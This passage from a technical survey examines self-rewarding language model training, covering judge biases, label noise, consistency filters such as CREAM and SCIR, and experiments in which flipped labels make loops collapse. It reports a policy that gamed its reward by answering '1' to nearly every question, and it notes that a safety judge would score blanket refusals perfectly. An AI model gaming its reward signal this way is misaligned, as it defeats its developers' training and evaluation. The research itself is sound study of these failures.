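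To build pairs of judgements, the method takes the response whose 11 scores vary most. The model compares the judgements behind those scores two at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the rubric more accurately. A rating system like the one used in chess then ranks the judgements. The top and bottom judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on both the judgement pairs and the response pairs.

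Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples raised it to 25.5%, and four iterations then raised it to 39.4%. Without the judge training, it reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on judging the judgements. The two versions were 0.6 points apart after the third iteration. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the final score was 29.1% with the judge training and 27.3% without it, each with an uncertainty of about two points.

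The researchers also tested the judges on responses from the starting model, which is more informative about label noise than testing them on rankings of human-written text. The table gives the judges' percent agreement with GPT-4, which served as the reference.

| Judge | Two random samples | Highest and lowest of seven, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Self-rewarding, fourth iteration | 53.0 | 78.4 |
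| Meta-Rewarding, fourth iteration | 57.4 | 79.3 |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict on the random pairs in both orders, so they should have been fairly easy. Yet even the best-trained judge in the table was only slightly better than chance, and with 170 pairs, the standard error is almost four points. The judges did far better on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scored of seven samples, as the argument for West-of-N predicts. Selecting these extremes made the labels usable, but counting each tie as half correct lowers the 79.3% to 64.5%, which implies that about half of these pairs were ties.

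Judging the judgements also created new biases. The model preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons before training and in 98% after one iteration. DPO then taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two iterations. The judge began to write scores such as 4.75, although the rubric allows only whole points. When two judgements had the same score, the model increasingly picked the one it saw first. After the second iteration, the researchers stopped training the judge and trained only on pairs of responses.

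They suggest comparing responses directly to avoid the crowded scale. Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning (*SERL*), which is a different method from the vote-based SeRL, does this. One model writes a group of responses, compares them in pairs and trains on both tasks, with no outside reward. *SERL* raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, from 52.4% to 59.9%. Self-judging still helped this policy, even though it started out much stronger than any of the 2024 models.

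### Scoring single steps of reasoning

Scoring whole solutions works poorly in mathematics, because a single wrong step can invalidate an otherwise correct solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy judges one step at a time. It writes six candidates for each next step and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins become a preference pair, and the solution continues from the one with the most. If all six have the same number of wins, the method discards the previous step and goes back.

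GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 88% of the time when it compared two steps, and 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions. The test changed both the method, from scoring to comparing, and the unit judged, from whole solutions to steps. Landesberg's results on chatbot responses suggest that comparing alone would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and compared their method with ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

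| Model and method | After fine-tuning | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

The evidence that the 72B model declined with whole-solution scores is weak, because two of the six benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others. On the four larger benchmarks, the model's average rose by 0.2 points with whole-solution scores and by 1.3 points with single-step scores. For the 7B model, the gains were 0.9 and 2.6 points. Judging single steps still gives better results, but by a smaller margin than in the averages over all six benchmarks.

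The model's judging ability came almost entirely from outside data. OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained to rate reasoning steps together produced about 4,200 judging examples. Fine-tuning on these and on worked solutions raised the 7B model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of self-labelling it was 92.2%. The test used only pairs on which the reward model and o1 agreed, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

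A form of length bias may also have remained. On MATH problems, the 72B model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, and each step became 58% longer. When a judge compares individual steps, a policy can win by putting more into each one.

### DICE: using the policy's own probabilities

A model trained with DPO can also score samples without a judging prompt, using its DPO reward, $\beta\,\Delta_\pi(y)$, also known as the implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, a method that uses this reward to label new samples.

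The policy first needs a round of DPO on existing preference pairs. It then writes 16 responses per prompt, and each gets the score

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\big]-\alpha|y|,$$

where $\pi_{\text{before}}$ is the model as it was before the latest round of DPO and $|y|$ is the length in characters. The highest- and lowest-scored responses become the pair.

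Without the length penalty and with $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose log-probability DPO raised from −230 to −210 gets a reward of 2, and one that it raised from −200 to −190 gets a reward of 1. The first response ranks higher, even though the policy is less likely to write it, because DPO raised its log-probability more. The reward extends whatever the policy learned in the last round of training to new responses, including any mistakes.

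Exact ties are very unlikely on this continuous scale, but the scores strongly favor longer responses. Without the penalty, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to bring this difference as close to zero as possible, which gave −21 characters. They also filled half of each training set with old preference pairs so that the policy would not learn only from its own labels.

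The comparison below is with a policy that is prompted to score its own responses from 0 to 5. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Labels | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Prompted scores, after two rounds | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE, after two rounds | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that prompted scores did worse because their scale was coarse, but their other results suggest that the difference came from length control. On Zephyr, one round with the implicit reward alone gave 13.3%, less than the 15.4% from prompted scores. Adding only the length penalty raised it to 18.9%, and adding the old pairs as well raised it to 19.0%. The implicit reward did better than prompted scores only with the length penalty, and prompted scores might also have improved with one.

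The policy's labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. That data is UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, a model related to GPT-4o. The comparison between the policy and the reward model is still fair, and it suggests that a policy can rank its own samples better than a separate reward model can. However, Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three iterations.

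### Training the judge on checkable tasks

All these loops have the same weakness. The policy changes with every iteration, but the judge either doesn't improve after its initial training or learns from its own judgments. Several laboratories have since trained the judge on evidence from outside the loop.

On its Kimi site, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes how Kimi K2, a large model from 2025, judged its own responses during training on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. Moonshot first trained the model's critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as the critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs, using rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, others guard against tricks that earn a high score without a good response, and people wrote others for particular kinds of task.

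K2 also answers questions whose answers a program can check, and these results keep updating the critic. If the critic has come to favour confident wrong solutions, the checks will penalise that preference. The judge in Meta-Rewarding had no such correction when its scores drifted towards 5. It is less clear how much this helps the critic judge writing, because checked mathematics answers contain no information about which of two poems is better. A critic could become excellent at spotting errors and still prefer long or flowery prose, which is presumably why Moonshot also needs rubrics against using such prose to raise scores.

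*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. DeepSeek trained one model both to write proofs and to find faults in them. A second layer of checking, called meta-verification, greatly reduced the number of faults the verifier invented. This is a narrower task than deciding which of two scores is fairer, as the model did in Meta-Rewarding, because whether a line of a proof contains an error has a definite answer. DeepSeek also used more computation to label proofs that were hard to verify, and those labels helped improve the verifier without human annotation.

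*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends self-judging to general tasks. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek reports that it no longer trains a conventional reward model. The policy scores the responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek writes that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough because the model can apply its own reasoning when it judges. The company uses this step to train specialist models, then trains a single final model to match more than ten of them.

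K2 and DeepSeek-V4 also have the model score its own samples, as Yuan and colleagues did in 2024, but they use reinforcement learning instead of DPO on best-and-worst pairs, and both train the judge deliberately. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but gives no label error rate or comparison with a separate reward model to support this. DeepSeek's use of the method is good evidence that self-scoring is practical at the scale of a leading laboratory. The small experiments of 2024 and 2025 remain more informative about the accuracy of the labels.

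## CREAM and later checks: using agreement to find doubtful self-labels

With the standard DPO loss, a self-rewarding loop labels a near-tie with the same certainty as a clear win. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that these overconfident labels do more damage with each iteration, because the model trains on them and then labels the next batch.

CREAM gets a second ranking from the previous checkpoint. If two responses are about equally good, which one scores higher depends on small accidents of training, so the current and previous checkpoints should often rank them differently.

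### Ranking the same responses twice

The current model $\pi_t$ samples five responses to each prompt and ranks them by its implicit reward, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. The previous checkpoint $\pi_{t-1}$ ranks the same five by its own implicit reward. CREAM uses the implicit reward because 7B models judge poorly when prompted. Using prompted scores in the same loop lowered Llama-3's average accuracy from 80.2% to 77.6% in one round.

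Kendall's $\tau$ measures how similar two rankings are. For $N$ responses,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{N(N-1)/2},\qquad c=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

The agreement rate $c$ is simply the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. CREAM averages it over all prompts to get $\bar c$. The current model's top-ranked response becomes the chosen one and its bottom-ranked response the rejected one, and the loss for their margin $m$ is

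$$\mathcal{L}=-\bar c\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\bar c)\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

The part multiplied by $\bar c$ is the ordinary DPO loss. The rest is the DPO loss for the same pair with its label reversed.

Suppose the current model ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E, and the previous one ranks them C, A, B, E, D. The rankings disagree on A–C, B–C and D–E and agree on the other seven pairs, so $\tau=(7-3)/10=0.4$ and $c=0.7$. If the only other prompt has $c=0.9$, $\bar c$ is 0.8 for both. A is the chosen response and E the rejected one. When training starts, $m=0$ and the pair's weight is $\bar c-\sigma(m)=0.3$, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The weight reaches zero at $m=1.39$, where $\sigma(m)=0.8$, and training reduces any larger margin.

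This is the soft-label loss from RLAIF, with the agreement rate in place of the judge's probability. But RLAIF gives each pair its own probability, while CREAM uses the same $\bar c$ for every pair in an iteration, so it lowers the model's confidence in the whole batch rather than only in the doubtful pairs. When Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own rate, Llama-3's accuracy after two rounds was 82.2% instead of 83.4%. They attribute the drop to noise in the individual rates, each computed from only five responses.

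In the first round, the previous checkpoint is $\pi_0$ itself, whose implicit reward is zero for every response, so CREAM ranks responses by their plain log-probability under $\pi_0$ instead. The paper gives the resulting agreement rate as 0.39 in one place and 0.73 in another. Two random rankings would agree at an average rate of 0.5, and at 0.39 the loss would teach the model to slightly prefer the response it had ranked last. A rate that low may come from response length rather than doubtful labels, since plain log-probabilities favour short responses and implicit rewards tend to favour long ones.

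### What CREAM gained

The main experiments used Llama-3 (2024) and Llama-2 (2023). After fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-written examples, each model went through two rounds of self-labelling. Most of the prompts were training questions from five benchmarks of science, common sense and mathematics, without their answers. The baseline was the same loop with ordinary DPO. Another version took its labels from an outside reward model that also had access to the known answers. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent.

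| Model | After fine-tuning | Baseline | CREAM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.2 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 49.4 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 59.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 55.4 | 49.3 | 57.5 | – |

On Llama-2 7B, CREAM mostly prevented damage. It avoided the baseline's nine-point fall but gained only about one point, whereas outside labels gained ten.

CREAM also protects accuracy in longer runs on Llama-3. The baseline's accuracy fell from 81.0% after one round of self-labelling to 79.3% after three and 68.6% after five. CREAM's accuracy peaked at 83.7% after three and was still 82.7% after five. CREAM is less robust when someone tampers with the training prompts, which also lowers its answer quality, according to Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*.

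Simply making the updates smaller did not work as well. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 gave Llama-3 81.3% accuracy after two rounds, and replacing the measured agreement rate with a hand-picked constant gave the same accuracy.

### High agreement with many wrong labels

In CREAM's second round on Llama-3, the two checkpoints agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 46% in the baseline. They agreed on both the best and the worst response for 59% of prompts, compared with 12% in the baseline and 5% for random rankings.

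These figures partly measure how much the model changed. A checkpoint identical to its predecessor would agree with it perfectly, even if its labels were wrong. CREAM's softer loss probably makes successive checkpoints more alike, which raises the agreement rate and brings the next round closer to ordinary DPO.

Wang and colleagues also tested the rankings on pairs with a known correct order. CREAM was more accurate than the baseline but never exceeded 70%. If the current model was 70% accurate on the pairs used to measure the checkpoints' 92% agreement, it misordered 30 of every 100. The previous checkpoint could have disagreed on at most 8 of those, so both misordered at least 22. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Still, two rankers with 70% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only 58% of pairs, so these checkpoints almost certainly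 shared many of their mistakes.

The weaker model, Llama-2 7B, did better when the comparison used the outside reward model, a more independent ranker, instead of the previous checkpoint. It averaged 50.2% after one round, compared with 48.8% using the previous checkpoint. Llama-3 scored almost the same with either ranker, at 81.6% and 81.7%.

### Comparing the prompted judge with the implicit reward

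One model can also label a pair in two ways, by answering a judging prompt or through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked how often the two labels agree. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B, they disagreed on 48–52% of pairs in every iteration, about the rate expected by chance.

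The implicit reward and the prompted judgements disagreed just as often on pairs from the previous round of training. There, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the labels the model was just trained on, which came from the previous checkpoint's prompted judgements. So the new judge's labels contradicted the old judge's about half the time. The new judge might have improved, but its labels were more likely close to random, since its accuracy on RewardBench was only about 50%.

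The repair, called SCIR, trains the model on a pair only when both kinds of label agree on which response is better. It relabels the pairs at each training step, so the labels come from the latest version of the model. The prompted judgement is an average over four prompts, which use two wordings, each with the responses in both orders.

SCIR also trains the two to agree. Let $P$ be the implicit reward's probabilities for the two possible verdicts and $Q$ the prompted judge's. The added loss is

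$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{1}[\max P>0.7]\big(D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)\big)+\mathbb{1}[\max Q>0.7]\big(D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+H(P)\big).$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If one labeller is more than 70% confident, the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ pulls the other towards it. The entropy $H$ penalises uncertainty, which keeps the two from agreeing at 50%.

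The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B, in percent.

| Labels | Before training | After three iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judgement | 10.65 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 14.15 |
| Outside reward model | 10.18 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 24.92 |

This is a large gain, and SCIR also raised the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 22.06% to 35.02%. But the agreement filter was one of several changes, and another was a length penalty. In the last iteration, SCIR raised Mistral-7B from 18.49% to 24.92%. Removing the added loss lowered the result to 22.69%, and removing the DPO training on agreed pairs lowered it to 22.43%, so neither part accounts for most of the gain.

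How much a filter like this can improve the labels depends on how accurate the weaker labeller is. If the two labellers are right 60% and 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right 74% of the time, by the same reasoning as for the two verdicts on each of Qian's pairs. If the weaker one is guessing at random, the labels they agree on are still right only 65% of the time, and the filter discards half the data.

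Zhou and colleagues found that labels on which the two kinds agreed were more accurate on RewardBench than either kind alone, both in the ordinary loop and with SCIR. Training the two to agree could spoil this advantage, since one may pick up the other's mistakes. That doesn't seem to have happened on the instruction-tuned model, where the agreed labels became more accurate over the iterations with SCIR and less accurate in the ordinary loop.

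### Keeping the chosen and rejected responses apart

As a policy improves, its worst samples improve too, which can leave little difference between the two responses in a pair. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B for four iterations. The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike.

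Close pairs are harder to label, and they may also teach less. The direction of a DPO update depends on the difference between the gradients for the two responses. The paper proves the bound

$$\|g_c-g_r\|\le K\,\|h_c-h_r\|,$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are their internal representations, and $K$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. If the representations converge and $K$ stays bounded, the update shrinks to nothing. The actual loop was not close to that limit. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 17.5% to 19.9% in the fourth iteration.

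Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap by taking responses from different stages of training. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's highest-scored response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scored of the 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary later model.
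3. The later model writes seven more responses. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen response, the best of them replaces it.
4. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Each iteration of this method includes two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two iterations of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

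| Model | After fine-tuning | Ordinary self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

The gains were large on the three mid-sized models and much smaller on the other two. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the gain came from the old rejected responses. Using them without the later model gave 25.73% after four iterations.

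This conflicts with the usual preference for on-policy data, since the initial model's responses may contain mistakes that the policy no longer makes. Xiao and colleagues also found that using the worst of many samples as the rejected response hurt training. The old responses may have helped here because the gap between chosen and rejected responses had become so small that restoring it mattered more than these drawbacks.

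The current model still scores every response, so the method makes pairs easier to label without improving the labeller. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* does not report what share of pairs were ordered correctly. A wide gap between the two responses also can't cancel a judge's bias. When an outside 13B judge replaced the model's own scores, the raw win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40% between the two iterations, but the length-corrected rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%. The researchers acknowledge that the method would stop working if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement.

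### Does agreement mean the label is right?

CREAM and SCIR both assume that a model is more likely to be right when its judgements agree. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this assumption in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and financial questions with known answers. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and counted an answer as consistent if its agreement score across the versions was at least 0.8.

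| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| Inconsistent | 6.8% | 3.5% |

Disagreement is a useful warning, since inconsistent answers were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% for consistent ones. But 60% of all the wrong answers were consistent, and 78% of those were identical in every version of the question. Keeping only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because consistent wrong answers still made up 5.05% of the total when perfect agreement was required.

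Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 random samples. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector based on agreement between samples did no better than chance at separating consistent errors from correct answers, which follows almost directly from defining these errors by agreement.

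Checking with a different model catches more of these consistent errors. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. The more recent models that Zhang and colleagues tested were both consistently wrong on 159 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. These findings are compatible because models can share far more errors than chance predicts and still make mostly different ones.

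Both experiments tested answers to questions, not preference labels. But the estimate that at least 22 of every 100 pairs were wrong in both of CREAM's rankings suggests that labels have the same problem, perhaps worse. Two checkpoints of one model have nearly the same weights and learned from the same data, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal factual errors or a bias toward long answers that they share. Such checks remove unstable labels much more readily than consistently wrong ones.

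The remaining errors can be the more harmful ones, because training reinforces mistakes that the labels share with the model (*SIMIT*, 2026).

A small number of consistent errors may still be tolerable. Late in the training of *ConsistRM*'s reward model, about 9.5% of the labels conflicted with the known preference, and removing them lowered the average benchmark score only from 73.5 to 73.3. Wilson and colleagues expect more damage where many prompts involve the same misconception, or where training repeats the same prompts until errors accumulate.

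Developers could also use disagreement to decide which pairs to send to a person or another outside labeller. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which obtaining labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were targeted, but not when they were picked at random. But if developers sent only pairs on which the model disagrees with itself, the outside labeller would never see the mistakes the model makes consistently, so they should also send some pairs on which it agrees with itself.

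## Flipping labels on purpose: how much noise a self-labelling loop can bear

Zhu and colleagues tested how many wrong labels a self-rewarding loop can tolerate by flipping a known share of the labels in a working loop and training on the result. They then repeated the experiment with a fixed judge. The comparison separates the direct harm of wrong labels from the further harm that occurs when a policy trained on them labels the next round.

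### Measuring the judge on the policy's own answers

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, and questions from SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. In each iteration, the policy wrote five answers per question and judged whether each one was safe. DPO then trained it on pairs of answers, one scored higher than the other. GPT-5's judgments of the same kind of answers served as a reference.

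Let $r(x,y)$ be the policy's score for an answer and $o(x,y)$ the reference's score, both between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues track two averages over answers from the current policy:

$$\text{answer quality}=\mathbb{E}\big[o(x,y)\big],\qquad \text{self-reward fidelity}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-|o(x,y)-r(x,y)|\big].$$

With yes-or-no verdicts, answer quality is the share of answers that GPT-5 labels safe, and fidelity is the share on which the policy's verdict matches GPT-5's. Fidelity can fall even if the judge stays the same, because the policy may start writing answers that are harder to judge.

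Suppose GPT-5 accepts nine of ten answers. A judge that accepts eight of those nine and rejects the bad one has a fidelity of 90%. A judge that accepts all ten has the same fidelity even though it can't rank any of them, which is a real weakness of the measure. Before training, Llama's answer quality was 89.9% and its fidelity was 84.8%, so a judge that called every answer safe would have had a higher fidelity than Llama.

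### Corrupting and correcting the labels

Zhu and colleagues lowered label fidelity by flipping each correct verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, which leaves a fidelity of $84.8\%\times(1-\varepsilon)$. A 5% flip rate gives 80.6%, and a 15% rate gives 72.1%. To raise fidelity, they corrected some of the wrong verdicts. They changed labels only in the first round.

With the model's own labels left unchanged, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three iterations. With corrected labels, it reached 95.6%. When 5% of the correct verdicts were flipped, quality rose only 0.3 points over the three iterations. It fell 6.1 points with 10% flipped and 13.3 points with 15% flipped.

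With 80% of the labels flipped, answer quality fell to 11.6%. We can infer little about ordinary noise from that result, because only 17% of the verdicts were still right and the labels mostly trained the policy to prefer unsafe answers. The loss with 15% flipped is more worrying, since most of the verdicts were still correct.

A wrong verdict also doesn't always produce a wrong pair. Suppose the judge errs equally often on safe and unsafe answers, and each pair combines an answer it called safe with one it called unsafe. The table gives the resulting share of pairs, assuming the two answers are independent.

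| Initial fidelity | Safe answer chosen over unsafe | Unsafe answer chosen over safe | Both safe or both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.8% | 38% | 1% | 61% |
| 72.1% | 22% | 3% | 75% |
| 17.0% | 1% | 35% | 64% |

These shares are rough because real answers to one question tend to be alike, but they suggest that correctly ordered pairs still outnumbered reversed ones by about seven to one at 72.1%. The flips mostly replaced useful pairs with pairs that had no correct order. The policy did not lose 13 points after one round of training on such data, and a loss that large would have been surprising.

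### What happened when the judge stayed fixed

For each level of corruption, Zhu and colleagues compared two runs that shared the same first update, made from the same questions, answers and altered labels. After that update, the current policy judged its own answers in one run, and a copy of the original model judged the policy's answers in the other. Both policies kept training and writing new answers. The table gives the change in answer quality, in percentage points, from the end of the first iteration to the end of the third.

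| Correct verdicts flipped | Initial fidelity | Policy keeps judging | Judge stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the first update lowered answer quality by only about half a point (13.3 − 12.8). Almost all of the decline came later, and only when the policy kept judging. At 17%, the first update alone lowered quality by nearly 30 points.

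The later loss was smaller with 20% of the labels flipped than with 15%, which suggests that the individual figures are noisy. The difference between the two kinds of judge is much too large and consistent for noise to explain.

The same weights generate the answers and judge them, so an update that changes the answers can also change the verdicts. If the verdicts get worse, the next round has more wrong labels. Training on those labels can make the judge worse again, even though no labels have been deliberately flipped since the first round.

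For a single small update, the effect depends on the direction of the gradients. Let $L_J$ be a loss that measures errors in judging, $g$ the gradient used to improve the answers and $\eta$ the step size. The update changes the judging loss by approximately

$$L_J(\theta-\eta g)-L_J(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_J(\theta),g\rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and judging improves along with the answers. If wrong labels turn $g$ far enough away, the product becomes negative and judging gets worse. Zhu and colleagues prove both cases for one step. They do not prove that the damage must accumulate over many rounds, so the evidence for that comes only from the experiments.

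The fixed judge still made mistakes, since its original fidelity was 84.8%, but none of its labels were deliberately flipped after the first round. The experiment shows that the answers can stay stable after one bad round if the judge doesn't get worse, but not whether they would stay stable if the flips continued, or at what rate of flipping they would stop being so.

### The same feedback with majority votes

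Majority-vote labels can deteriorate similarly. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), label accuracy kept falling before the policy's performance collapsed. Leaving out the wrong labels stabilised training, which is evidence that they contributed to the collapse. But this method won't work in a loop without known answers, because it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one such collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in which the policy came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1, while its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996.

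Shafayat and colleagues avoided the feedback by collecting majority votes once, from the starting model, and storing them as labels for the whole run. Training was much more stable than with votes from the changing policy, and performance was comparable. The stored labels contained the starting model's mistakes but could not get worse during training.

A fixed judge also has a drawback. With untouched labels, Zhu and colleagues' Llama reached 91.5% with a fixed judge and 92.2% when it judged for itself. The fixed judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8%, while the changing judge's rose to 91.1%. The difference in answers is small after three iterations, but a fixed judge can limit progress in longer runs, as Chu and colleagues found with J-Zero.

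### Where improvement turns into decline

Even with untouched labels, three iterations lowered Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. Its initial fidelity was 71.8%. With CREAM, which softens the labels when successive checkpoints disagree, answer quality fell only to 56.4%. Correcting 10–20% of the wrong verdicts raised initial fidelity to between 74.6% and 77.4%, but answer quality still didn't improve. It improved steadily over the first one or two iterations only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of the wrong verdicts, which raised initial fidelity to about 80% or higher.

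That is close to the level at which the 8B model stopped gaining, but 80% is not a general threshold. On ARC, a set of reasoning questions, Qwen3-4B improved from 32.2% to 34.6% with an initial fidelity of only 78.5%. The fidelity needed for improvement probably depends on the kind of errors the judge makes as well as their number, since consistent errors do more harm than random ones.

The evidence is also narrow. Zhu and colleagues ran the controlled experiments on two Llama models, and their other tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The main results are for safety, where any harmless answer is acceptable under the judging instructions. A policy that refused every question could therefore score perfectly, so higher answer quality need not mean more useful answers.

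GPT-5 both measures quality and serves as the reference for fidelity, so its errors would affect both. In one failing run of Qwen2.5-7B, evaluating with a small safety classifier instead of GPT-5 changed the measured final answer quality by at most one point. This makes it less likely that the collapse is an artifact of using GPT-5 as the evaluator, though neither evaluator replaces human judgement.

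Estimating fidelity doesn't take many reference labels. On a healthy run with a fidelity of 91.1%, estimates from 32 labels averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. On a failing run at 74.4%, they averaged 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. So 32 labels are enough to tell these two runs apart, but not to determine whether a policy is just above or just below 80%. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell to 1.1 and 1.7 points.

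The choice of training prompts alone can also make a self-rewarding loop collapse, even if nobody changes a label.

### Protecting the verdicts during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called Projection Decoupling Defense, which falls between keeping the judge fixed and letting it change freely. At the start of each round, the method computes the directions of weight change that would most directly alter the policy's verdicts on 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs. During training, it halves the part of every update that lies in those directions, so the policy can still learn but its verdicts change less.

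On Llama-3.2-3B with untouched labels, this raised final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting 88.6%. It lowered the three stronger models' scores by only 0.2–0.3 points and added about 2.4% to the 8B Llama's training time.

The method needs no reference labels, but it removes changes in judgement whether they are good or bad. In the 8B model's third iteration with untouched labels, 45.2% of what the method removed, measured by squared size, would have improved the judging, and 40.1% would have harmed it. The researchers could not classify the rest. This tradeoff may be acceptable for a loop at risk of collapse, but it makes little sense for one whose judge is improving.

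### Iterative DPO with an outside labeller

Labels can also be wrong when the policy doesn't judge itself. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B and randomly flipped a fixed share of the labels in every round. The first round used human comparisons of helpfulness. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, and UltraRM-13B, a separate reward model, scored them to make the next pairs. The table gives the policy's win rate (%) against the model before DPO, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

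| Labels flipped in every round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the dips after the second round with 10% and 30% of labels flipped are uncertain, but noise clearly reduced the gains. At 50%, the labels contained no information and the policy's win rate stayed roughly the same. It fell well below its starting point only at 70%, where most of the labels were reversed.

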